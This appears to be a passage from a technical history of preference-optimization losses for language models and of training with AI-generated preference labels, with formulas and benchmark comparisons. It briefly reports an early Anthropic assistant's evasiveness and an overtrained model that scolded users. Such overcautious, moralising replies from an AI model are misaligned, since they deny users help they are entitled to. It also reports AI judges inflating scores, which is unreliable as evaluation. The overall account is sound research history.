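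PPO had been difficult to use for just as long, and all four papers give this as their reason for looking elsewhere. The difficulty became a common problem only after ChatGPT, when many more researchers wanted to train an assistant. That increase probably explains the timing of RRHF and PRO, whose papers both used ChatGPT's answers and compared their results with those of ChatGPT or PPO.

ChatGPT's release explains SLiC-HF less well. Google's researchers had already published the loss by then, and applying it to learned preferences was an obvious next step. The robotics papers also suggest that some of this work would have happened without ChatGPT. A method like SLiC-HF would probably still have appeared by the end of 2023, but perhaps not four methods in 80 days.

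Measured from the first public versions, SLiC-HF appeared a little over five weeks after RRHF, and DPO appeared less than two weeks after SLiC-HF. RRHF came about a year after its predecessor, BRIO, and SLiC-HF came seven and a half months after its own, SLiC. During that time, anyone who had read either earlier paper and had OpenAI's comparisons could have applied the paper's method to them.

### Why DPO became the standard

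DPO's advantages were its simplicity and its exact link to RLHF. It was not the first of these methods, and its experiments were no more convincing than SLiC-HF's. It needed almost no tuning, and Rafailov and colleagues hardly adjusted $\beta$ for their summarization and dialogue results. The ranking losses from summarization worked, but someone had to choose their margins and imitation weights, and no formula defined the policy they should produce.

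The DPO paper won a runner-up award at NeurIPS in December 2023. By then, the Zephyr and Tulu 2 models had been trained with the method. In 2024, Meta switched from PPO to DPO for its Llama 3.1 models.

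## Did the variants of DPO add anything?

In the year after DPO appeared, other researchers published several losses meant to correct its faults, the best known being IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO. Each came with evidence that it beat DPO, but the advantage often shrank or vanished when other people ran the comparison or tuned every method properly. The source of the training data tended to matter more than the loss.

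| Variant | First public version | Time after DPO | Complaint about DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | October 18, 2023 | Under five months | Ignores the reference model when judges are unanimous |
| KTO | December 2023 | Six months | Needs pairs of responses |
| ORPO | March 2024 | Nine months | Needs a reference model and an earlier round of supervised fine-tuning |
| SimPO | May 2024 | Almost a year | Scores responses differently from the way the model generates them |

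### IPO and unanimous judges

DPO bases its target gap between two responses on the log-odds that people prefer one to the other. Azar, Rowland and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023) that near certainty, a small change in probability produces a large change in log-odds. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to its log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. At 100% the log-odds are infinite, so when judges are unanimous, the target gap is infinite too and no value of $\beta$ can restrain DPO.

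Unanimous data are common even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer a response, three judges will all choose it about half the time, and a dataset with one judge per pair is always unanimous.

The remedy was to use the probability of winning itself instead of its log-odds, which is why the method is called *identity preference optimization* (IPO). IPO maximizes the policy's chance of beating a response drawn from a fixed comparison policy, minus the usual KL penalty. Let $h$ be the change in the preferred response's log-probability from its value under the reference model, minus the corresponding change for the rejected response.

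The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, every judgment pulls $h$ toward 5 in favor of the response that won. If $h$ overshoots, the loss pulls it back. When judges disagree about a pair, the opposing pulls settle somewhere in between:

| Share of people who prefer the response | 60% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of $h$ that DPO aims for | 4.1 | 29.4 | Unlimited |
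| Value of $h$ that IPO aims for | 1.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Azar and colleagues tested this on problems with two or three possible actions and a handful of comparisons, not on a language model. When one action had won all its comparisons, DPO learned to always choose it at every value of $\beta$ they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy if $\beta$ was large. They wrote that these experiments were "sufficient to prove" IPO better suited to learning from sampled preferences. That is too strong, because their policy was a table of at most three probabilities, which can't generalize from one pair to another. A network does, and this may limit the problem in practice.

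Like DPO, IPO can also favor worse responses when the policy can't represent every possible set of probabilities and some pairs of responses are compared much more often than others. In a toy problem from *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), three responses had true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy had only one adjustable number. When 50 of the 60 comparisons involved the same two responses, both methods made the best response the least likely. DPO earned an average reward of 0.90 and IPO 0.97, while choosing at random would have earned 1. When the comparisons were spread evenly, DPO made the best response the most likely.

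### KTO and single responses

DPO can't learn from a user's "thumbs down" on a chatbot's answer without a second answer to compare. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), from Stanford and the company Contextual AI, introduced a loss designed for ratings of single answers. Contextual AI had announced the method in December 2023. Its full name, Kahneman–Tversky optimization, refers to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, and each further dollar gained or lost matters less.

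KTO treats the change in a response's log-probability, $r = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, like the dollar amount. In its simplest form the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{for a good response,} \\ 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{for a bad one.} \end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is an estimate of how far the whole policy has drifted from the reference model, so a good response has to gain more than that drift. The program computes this estimate with little computation by matching prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch.

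KTO also weights examples differently from DPO, which gives the most weight to the pairs that the model gets most wrong. KTO gives little weight to any response that scores far above or below the reference point. If the scaled score of a response labeled good is 5 below the reference point, its weight is less than 0.01, while a DPO pair misranked by the same amount would have a weight of 0.99. This low weight protects KTO from mislabeled data, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may also ignore examples that are correctly labeled but hard.

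"Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" tested KTO on Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, splitting each preference pair into one good and one bad response. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO did about as well as DPO, as judged by GPT-4. Without supervised fine-tuning, KTO did better on the Llama models, and significantly better at 7 and 30 billion parameters. DPO models trained without that stage tended to ramble. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama, KTO still outperformed DPO after 90% of the good examples were removed.

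The largest gain was in grade-school math, where replacing DPO with KTO raised one model's score from 40.0 to 53.5. In another test, a KTO model trained on only one response per prompt, with 72% less data than the DPO model, won 63.1% of its comparisons against a reference answer, while the DPO model won 60.0%. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly four points, so the test shows that KTO can manage with less data but not that it is better.

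In the same experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues tried a much cruder method. They gave every preferred response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1, then ran a simplified PPO on the fixed dataset. This did surprisingly well, matching DPO on every model except the largest, though it was sensitive to its settings. Much of DPO's benefit may come simply from showing a model good and bad responses. The researchers concluded that no single loss is best everywhere.

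### ORPO and SimPO drop the reference model

DPO usually follows a round of supervised fine-tuning and keeps a second model in memory. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) tried to avoid both in *ORPO*. They had noticed that supervised fine-tuning of a small model on only the preferred responses in Anthropic's comparisons made the rejected responses more probable too, presumably because both kinds are plausible dialogue.

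ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) adds a penalty for this to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so one stage of training does both jobs. Let $p_w$ and $p_l$ again be the average log-probabilities per token. The penalty is

$$-\lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds}(y) = \frac{e^{p}}{1 - e^{p}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. Apart from the odds, this is very close to PRO, which had also combined a ranking loss on average log-probabilities with imitation. With averages of −2 and −3, as in the example used to compare the spring 2023 losses, ORPO's penalty is 0.29 before multiplying by $\lambda$, and PRO's loss was 0.31. The odds make more difference when the model is confident. Averages of −0.5 and −1 are 0.5 apart, but the log-odds are 0.97 apart.

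A Mistral 7B model trained with ORPO won 12.2% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge. Zephyr, trained from the same base model with DPO, won 11.0%. Each figure has a standard error of about one point, so the difference is not clear. The two models also scored almost the same on MT-Bench, at 7.32 and 7.34 respectively. ORPO achieved much the same result as DPO with a simpler training procedure. Hong and colleagues also tried DPO on Llama 2 and got outputs they could not evaluate, probably because the training run failed rather than because DPO is flawed.

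Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, objected to DPO's score. DPO measures a response's probability relative to the reference model, but a finished model generates text without consulting the reference model. After DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO (simple preference optimization) uses that average directly:

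$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(p_w - p_l) - \gamma\big).$$

RRHF had used the same score as SimPO 13 months earlier, as Meng and colleagues note, and PRO had already put it into the logistic function. SimPO added a fixed scale $\beta$, usually 2 to 2.5, and a margin $\gamma$, usually 0.5 to 1.5. It also removed the imitation term, relying on a low learning rate and varied data to keep the model from forgetting how to write.

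SimPO's margin was not new either. Meta had used one in the reward model for Llama 2-Chat, and a 1967 model by Rao and Kupper contains an older one. In that model, judges declare a tie unless the difference between two items exceeds a threshold $\alpha$, and the probability of a win is $\sigma(r_w - r_l - \alpha)$, the same expression as SimPO's. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes this model and uses it to let DPO learn from tied pairs, which make ordinary DPO worse.

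### How much did the loss matter?

SimPO's stronger contribution was a careful comparison, in which Meng and colleagues trained the same models on the same data with each of nine losses. They stressed that all the methods need tuning. In the "base" test below, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B themselves and used the responses in UltraFeedback. In the "chat" test, they started from Mistral's own chat model and had it write the responses. The AlpacaEval 2 figures correct for response length, and Arena-Hard consists of 500 technical problems.

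| | AlpacaEval 2, base | Arena-Hard, base | MT-Bench, base | AlpacaEval 2, chat | Arena-Hard, chat | MT-Bench, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 1.3% | 6.3 | 17.1% | 12.6% | 7.5 |
| RRHF | 11.6% | 5.8% | 6.7 | 25.3% | 18.1% | 7.6 |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9% | 7.3% | 7.4 | 24.1% | 18.9% | 7.8 |
| DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 7.3 | 26.8% | 16.3% | 7.6 |
| IPO | 11.8% | 7.5% | 7.2 | 20.3% | 16.2% | 7.8 |
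| KTO | 13.1% | 5.6% | 7.0 | 24.5% | 17.9% | 7.7 |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 7.0% | 7.3 | 24.5% | 20.8% | 7.7 |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 16.6% | 7.3 | 32.1% | 21.0% | 7.6 |

IPO, KTO and ORPO did not beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in either test. SimPO did, by five or six points, but MT-Bench showed no difference between them. GPT-4 models judged all three benchmarks.

The best-known SimPO model, a version of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, scored 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2, 17 points above GPT-4 Turbo. Its training data came from a stronger reward model, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of SimPO's loss. Human voters in Chatbot Arena moved the model up from 36th place to 25th, a much smaller improvement than the AlpacaEval score suggests.

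Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, gave a reason to expect small differences. Teaching a model to pick the better of two responses is a binary classification problem, and statisticians have studied losses for those for decades. DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC all have the form $f(\beta h)$ with a different convex function $f$. If $z = \beta h$, the three functions and their effects are:

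| | $f(z)$ | Push to widen the gap at $z = 0.3$ | At $z = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | $\log(1 + e^{-z})$ | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| IPO (squared) | $(z - 1)^2$ | 1.4 | −4, so it narrows the gap |
| SLiC (hinge) | $\max(0, 1 - z)$ | 1 | 0 |

SLiC-HF fits the scheme only loosely, because Google's original loss had no reference model and included an imitation term. But the scheme shows how easy it is to produce variants. The researchers listed three more functions from the statistics literature that nobody had yet turned into a preference loss, including the exponential loss behind AdaBoost, a 1995 algorithm.

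They then trained summarizers with all six loss functions at many values of $\beta$. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its quality rose and then fell in about the same way for every loss. The best $\beta$ was around 1 for the squared losses and around 10 for the others. In a second test, with Google's PaLM 2 judging 2,000 summaries, the losses again performed about equally well, and the choice of $\beta$ mattered more than the choice of loss. Six of the ten researchers had also written the IPO paper, and they found no clear advantage for IPO over a well-tuned DPO.

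Alexey Gorbatovski and colleagues similarly found in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) that ORPO performed as well as DPO once they gave it a separate supervised stage and a $\beta$ to tune. Their results depended more on whether a loss compared two responses or rated them one at a time than on how it computed the scores.

All four variants are follow-ups by the definition used elsewhere in this history, since their inventors cite DPO and set out to improve it. IPO contributed a useful diagnosis, but its squared loss was one of several standard fixes. ORPO and SimPO mostly recombined parts of RRHF, PRO and DPO, though they usefully save memory by not needing a reference model. KTO is the strongest candidate for a separate invention, because it made a different kind of data usable.

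Many more variants followed. In their survey of DPO, Liu and colleagues sort them by the data they use, how they learn, the constraints they impose and the model properties they try to control. Several aim to be fair to people with minority preferences. One of these is abbreviated GRPO, as is DeepSeek's unrelated algorithm.

### Preferred responses that become less likely

In early 2024, several groups noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred response as well as the rejected one. The DPO loss permits this. Suppose the log-probability of the preferred response falls by 3 and that of the rejected response falls by 6. The loss is the same as if the preferred response had risen by 2 and the rejected one had fallen by 1, but the preferred response is a twentieth as likely as before. The lost probability goes to unjudged responses outside the dataset.

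Some decline is unavoidable. For responses drawn from the reference model, the average change in log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta),$$

which is never positive. If supervised fine-tuning has already taught the reference model to write like the preferred responses, these will tend to lose probability whenever the policy changes. A large fall is more worrying. Ethayarajh and colleagues saw a similar decline with KTO when the learning rate was too high.

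In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) cited four earlier papers on the problem and studied a related one. They measured how often a trained model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Four open chat models, including Zephyr and Llama 2-Chat, did so for 40 to 42% of pairs, or 53 to 54% after averaging over length. Perfect training would have produced more than 90% in most cases.

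They then trained three models with DPO on Anthropic's comparisons, using three random seeds for each. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia run that they describe in detail, the loss fell steadily, but by the time the model began to overfit, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. DPO mostly widened the gap between responses in pairs that were already in the right order.

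The cause is that the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. If that probability is $e^c$ times as high, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the DPO loss is below $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. In the earlier example, $c$ was 7 and $\beta$ was 0.1, so the loss had to fall from 0.69 at the start to below 0.40. If $c$ were 30, which is plausible for long responses, the loss would have to fall below 0.05.

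DPO can still improve models. Early in training, the share of correctly ranked pairs rose together with the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. Later, the ranking kept improving while the answers got worse. This also weakens the motivation for SimPO, since ranking the training pairs better doesn't necessarily mean the model is better.

In the SimPO paper, Meng and colleagues called the work of Chen and colleagues concurrent with their own observation that DPO ranks only half of its pairs correctly. Both papers came out in May 2024, but they were not independent. Both teams included Princeton researchers, and Chen and colleagues thanked SimPO co-author Mengzhou Xia for discussions.

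### Fresh samples

DPO also works better with responses from the current model, a finding that spread quickly. In *iterative DPO*, the model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge or reward model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains the model on those pairs. The improved model then writes the next batch. *Online DPO* does this continually during training.

Tang and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the benefit. Close to the reference model, each smooth loss in their family acts like IPO's, with a squared penalty on $h$ that holds the policy near its starting point, but only on responses in the dataset. The gradient of the true KL penalty has the same form as the gradient of this squared penalty, but uses responses sampled from the current policy. An offline loss can therefore keep the policy near the reference model on the dataset's responses while letting it drift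 on others. In their experiments, the two penalties rose together at first but diverged once the policy had moved far enough.

Several groups arrived at this approach within months of each other. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* used iterative DPO in January 2024, with the model as its own judge. In March, *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* applied the idea to IPO. Winata and colleagues note that online IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD, a 2023 algorithm that looks for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons. The match is less surprising given that Rémi Munos was the first author of the Nash-MD paper and a co-author of the IPO paper.

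Iterative DPO's gains may come only partly from using new responses. It also uses a separate model to judge those responses, and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, found in controlled experiments that this explicit preference model was a key factor in its advantage. Zhang's method keeps a preference model but avoids repeated sampling. It trains the preference model first, then trains the policy on that model's estimated probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels.

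This also addresses IPO's complaint. When only one person has judged a pair, a preference model trained on many pairs may estimate that 80% of people would make the same choice, which gives DPO a finite target. If Zhang is right, some of the faults that researchers blamed on DPO's loss came from training directly on single judgments, and the kind of reward model that DPO removed can fix them.

### What model developers adopted

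Developers of large open models mostly kept DPO and changed the data or added small corrections. According to the paper on ties by Chen and colleagues, Meta discarded pairs of responses that were similar in quality when it trained Llama 3. For Qwen2, Alibaba sampled responses from the current model and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. Meta also added an imitation term to stop preferred responses from losing probability, much as SLiC-HF and RRHF had done in 2023.

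The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3, released in November 2024, using DPO with each log-ratio averaged over the response's length. This combines DPO's reference model with the averaging in RRHF and SimPO. The institute's OLMo 3, released in 2025, still had a DPO stage between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Hugging Face's SmolLM3, from the same year, used a variant called anchored preference optimization, which gives developers more control over whether the preferred response's probability rises or falls.

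### Losses proposed by AI

If a new variant needs only a new function $f$, a program can search for one. In June 2024, Chris Lu and colleagues had GPT-4 do this in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*. GPT-4 wrote each candidate loss as a few lines of code. The researchers trained a model with it and gave GPT-4 the model's benchmark score, and GPT-4 then proposed another loss.

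The loss they recommended, DiscoPOP, blends DPO's logistic loss with the exponential loss, in proportions that depend on how far ahead the preferred response is. It was competitive with human-designed losses. Only four months earlier, Tang and colleagues had listed the exponential loss as unused and found it about as good as the others. GPT-4 had therefore found a new curve within a known scheme, and the same could be said of several of the human variants.

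## How did several groups come to use AI-generated preference labels?

Language models had been producing preference labels for a year and a half by the time researchers used GPT-4 to propose loss functions. Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* in December 2022, and at least seven more papers on AI-generated labels had appeared by February 2024. Some groups used a stronger model as the judge, some used the model they were training, and two found ways to label a pair of responses without having any model judge it.

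### Labels from written principles

To cure the evasiveness of their April 2022 assistant, Anthropic's researchers wanted a model that would refuse harmful requests and explain why, and they wanted to train it without new human labels on harm. They began with a model that they had trained by RLHF to be helpful and nothing else, so it would assist with almost anything. The method then has five steps:

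1. The helpful model answers a prompt designed to provoke bad behavior. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. The model writes a critique of its own answer under a written principle, then revises the answer. It does this four times, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.
3. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.
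4. The new model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate *feedback model* reads both, along with a principle, and chooses between them. One principle asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
5. The researchers train a reward model on these choices and run reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

The fourth step gives more than a yes or no. The program reads off the probability $p$ that the feedback model assigns to the first response, and the reward model minimizes

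$$-p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores. As usual with the Bradley–Terry model, the best gap is the log-odds of $p$, so near certainty calls for a very large one. These soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, it usually ended up almost certain, and the trained assistant became more extreme. The researchers fixed this by forcing every such probability into the range from 40% to 60%.

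People still supplied all the labels for helpfulness. The reward model learned from 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons on harmlessness.

In conversations with crowdworkers, the resulting 52-billion-parameter assistant was less harmful than RLHF models of similar helpfulness, and it was almost never evasive. But the comparison was somewhat unfair to RLHF. Anthropic told these crowdworkers to prefer a reasoned refusal to an evasive one, but it had given no such instruction when it collected the human harm labels used to train the RLHF models. The experiment shows that a developer can change an assistant's goals by rewriting a few sentences, but it doesn't show that AI judges recognize harm better than people do.

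Adding more principles to the method did not make the revisions less harmful. The critiques were often inaccurate, and large models revised about as well without writing them first. Too much training produced an assistant that scolded users or told them "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts.

### Labels without a judge

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, assumed that a larger model with more and better examples in its prompt usually writes a better answer. The researchers, from the Korean company NAVER and the university KAIST, had five setups of LLaMA answer the same 10,000 prompts. They ranked the setups from a 30-billion-parameter model with three carefully written sample conversations down to a 7-billion-parameter model with one ordinary sample, then ranked the answers to each prompt in the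 same order. They called the final model ALMoST.

The rule often fails for individual answers, so the team discarded pairs in which the supposedly better answer was suspiciously short, as well as pairs that a reward model trained on Stack Exchange data ranked the other way. About 13,000 pairs remained. A reward model trained on them agreed with 65.2% of Anthropic's human judgments of helpfulness. A model trained on Anthropic's own data agreed with 71.8%, and always choosing the longer answer matched 59.4%. Without the length filter and related checks, the synthetic-data model's agreement fell to 55.5%. Prompts mattered more than size. GPT-4 preferred the answers of a 7-billion-parameter model prompted with the careful samples to Alpaca's in 52 of 160 comparisons, but preferred those of a 30-billion-parameter model prompted with ordinary samples in only 39.

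In July 2023, Yang, Klein and colleagues at Meta and two Californian universities published *RLCD*, which used one model and two prompts to produce preference pairs. One prompt asks for a harmless response and the other for a harmful one, and the program labels the first response as preferred. The researchers argued that two answers to the same prompt are often about equally good, so a weak judge's choice between them is mostly noise, whereas contrasting prompts make the answers differ more.

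Anthropic's code was not public, so Yang and colleagues rebuilt its labeling method for comparison. Their figures show how often each reward model agreed with people on 2,000 comparisons for each task:

| Model that produced the labels | Harmlessness, AI judge | Harmlessness, contrasting prompts | Helpfulness, AI judge | Helpfulness, contrasting prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 35.6% | 52.4% | 60.6% | 64.4% |
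| LLaMA, 30 billion parameters | 45.7% | 55.9% | 66.2% | 66.7% |

On harmlessness, the AI judge was less accurate than chance. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that judging harm took a model well above 10 billion parameters and worked examples in the prompt. Yang and colleagues left such examples out of their main tests. Human raters clearly preferred the assistant trained with contrasting prompts with the smaller model, but the two methods were nearly level with the larger one.

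Labels from contrasting prompts can also be wrong, since a model may fail to follow the instruction or may write a bad answer. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) raises this objection and adds a score from the model itself to check the labels.

### Labels from a stronger model

A simpler method was to pay a better model to judge responses. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, May 2023) did this so that academics could test training methods without hiring human judges. The Stanford-led team built 13 simulated judges by varying the prompts and examples it gave to OpenAI's models, including GPT-4.

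The researchers checked the simulated judges against the majority vote of three crowdworkers. The judges agreed with the majority 65% of the time, and another crowdworker did so 66% of the time. A thousand simulated judgments cost $12, compared with $300 for human ones. A cheaper set, used for training, cost $6.

The researchers then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with PPO on different labels for the same 10,000 prompts, and had people compare the results with an OpenAI model:

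| Training labels | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Human | 55% |
| A single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Simulated judges with added errors | 43% |
| None (the starting model) | 44% |

Human labels were more useful than the same number of AI labels. The five-point gap is not certain, because the test had 805 prompts and each figure has a standard error of almost two points. A developer with a fixed budget could also buy many more AI labels than human ones.

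Dubois and colleagues deliberately reversed a quarter of the simulated training labels at random, because they wanted their simulator to behave like a group of inconsistent human labelers. With human labels, too much optimization eventually made answers worse. The noisy simulator reproduced this, but when a single GPT-4 prompt both labeled the training data and judged the results, quality seemed to keep rising, which would have led a developer who relied on that setup to train for too long.

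Google made the most direct comparison with human labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, first posted in September, used a large version of PaLM 2 to label pairs and the smallest version as the policy. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a term from *Constitutional AI*. The conference version of 2024 reports these human evaluations:

| | AI labels | Human labels |
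|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

When raters directly compared a model trained on AI labels with one trained on human labels, they preferred the first model's summaries 50% of the time and its helpful replies 52% of the time, neither significantly different from a tie. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Combining the two kinds did not improve on human labels alone.

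The large PaLM 2's labels matched people's on 78% of summary comparisons. Lee and colleagues compared this with the 73–77% agreement among OpenAI's human judges, but the comparison favors the AI because Lee and colleagues had kept only pairs on which the original human judge was confident. The result from training is better evidence, and slightly surprising. The final policies were equally good, even though the reward model trained on AI labels predicted human choices of summaries less accurately than the one trained on human labels (74% against 79%).

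In October, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, used GPT-4 on a much larger scale to produce the ratings used to train Zephyr. For each prompt, they collected four answers from a pool of 17 models. They gave GPT-4 all four together, and it rated each from 1 to 5 for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave reasons for its ratings.

Three students checked 400 comparisons. GPT-4 agreed with their majority choice 68.6% of the time and with an individual student 59.7% of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another. The students could also declare a tie, so random answers would have matched only a third of the time, and these rates can't be compared directly with Google's higher ones.

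### Labels from the model itself

If the model being trained is already one of the best, there may be no stronger model to judge its replies. But judging replies can be easier than writing them, so a model might still learn from its own judgments. Lee and colleagues tested this by having a small PaLM 2 model score replies from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, without using a reward model. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and people preferred the trained version's replies 66% of the time.

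In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) at Meta and New York University let the judge improve along with the policy. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. During iterative DPO, the model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and gave each one three scores out of 5. Over three versions, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%, and its grades also matched human rankings better.

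This loop still relied on human preferences. The grading examples came from human rankings in the OpenAssistant data, and the new prompts came from Llama 2-Chat, which was trained with RLHF. Yuan and colleagues also used Claude 2 to help decide when to stop training. The gains did not extend to mathematics and logical reasoning, and they concluded that the method mainly helped the model use its existing knowledge.

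*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers guarantees for a simplified version of self-rewarding training, in which a response's reward is the log-probability the model already gives it. This training makes a model more consistent with itself. A confident but mistaken model could become more confident, so the guarantees don't replace a comparison with human judgments.

In February 2024, Shangmin Guo and colleagues used AI labels for online training in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, where a judge model compared the current policy's responses. Thomas Mesnard and Johan Ferret worked on both this paper and Google's RLAIF. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) replaced choices between two responses with online AI rewards.

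### Separate inventions or one new ability?

| Work | First version | Source of the label | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional AI* | December 2022 | A written principle | Anthropic's own model |
| Kim and colleagues | May 2023 | Model size and prompt quality | None |
| Dubois and colleagues | May 2023 | A stronger model | GPT-4 and other OpenAI models |
| Yang and colleagues | July 2023 | Contrasting prompts | None |
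| Lee and colleagues | September 2023 | A stronger model, or one of equal size | PaLM 2 |
| Cui and colleagues | October 2023 | A stronger model | GPT-4 |
| Yuan and colleagues | January 2024 | The model itself | Llama 2 70B |
| Guo and colleagues | February 2024 | A model that judges during training | A separate language model |

All five papers from 2023 cite *Constitutional AI*, so they are follow-ups, but ALMoST and RLCD took their own approach. Both label each pair of responses by how the program produced them. RLCD came two months after ALMoST, and neither paper cites the other, so their shared approach may be a small case of independent invention.

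The other groups mostly relied on the same fact, that language models had become usable judges. Once they had, asking one which answer was better was an obvious step. In Google's results, agreement with people rose with model size. The large, small and extra-small versions of PaLM 2 agreed with people on 78%, 74% and 63% of summary comparisons, and the smallest chose by position, regardless of content, in 56% of pairs. All three had been instruction-tuned, meaning trained to carry out written requests. This was convenient but not strictly necessary, since Anthropic's basic method used a pretrained model with worked examples instead.

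Minae Kwon and colleagues had already taken a similar step. Their work, as described in the survey *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023), used GPT-3 to turn a description of the desired behavior into a reward. Dorsa Sadigh, who had worked on preference learning for robots since 2017, was one of Kwon's co-authors. Bibliographies date Kwon's paper to either 2022 or 2023, so it may be as old as *Constitutional AI*.

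Groups outside the large companies usually used GPT-4 as the judge. Dubois and colleagues acknowledged that their method assumes access to a model much stronger than the one being trained. GPT-4 had itself been trained with RLHF, so its labels also passed on some of the human judgment that OpenAI had paid for.

### Objections to AI labels

The most serious worry is that a policy inherits its judge's biases and then amplifies them. Lee and colleagues raised this themselves, and recommended trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment. A model that learned from human text and human ratings can hardly be free of human bias, although the 2023 survey lists this freedom as an advantage of AI labels. When one judge produces millions of labels, its mistakes are also all biased in the same direction, so they don't partly cancel out as different people's mistakes do.

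Some biases are easy to reduce. Google's team reduced the judge's preference for one position by showing it each pair in both orders and averaging the results. Length bias is harder to reduce because people share it. In AlpacaFarm, crowdworkers and simulated judges both favored longer answers. When Lee and colleagues corrected for length, the win rates for summaries fell to 59% with AI labels and 61% with human labels. Length bias was therefore no worse with AI labels than with human ones, but in both cases the improvement had looked larger than it was.

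A judge may also prefer text that resembles its own. Cui and colleagues tried to separate style from quality by including strong and weak models from the same family, so that similar-sounding answers would receive different ratings. They also compared three kinds of judge on 266 pairs involving their trained model:

| Share of comparisons won | AlpacaEval | Evol-Instruct | UltraChat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
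| GPT-4 as judge | 83.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% | 67.3% |
| Claude 3 as judge | 95.1% | 59.6% | 73.5% | 76.1% |
| People as judges | 78.5% | 68.1% | 46.3% | 64.3% |

The averages for GPT-4 and people are close only because GPT-4 gave scores that were too high on two tests and too low on the third. Claude 3 supplied none of the training labels but gave even higher scores, so GPT-4's bias toward its own preferences can't fully explain its scores. AI judges may share preferences that people don't, so checking one AI judge with another is not enough.

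### How much developers rely on them now

Developers of commercial models rarely disclose what share of their labels comes from AI, so more is publicly known about how they use these labels than about how many they use. According to the 2025 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the use of AI judges has spread from labeling pairs to evaluating finished models and to *rubric-based rewards*, where a judge model scores a response against a list of criteria for a good response. These rewards extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no answer that a program can check.

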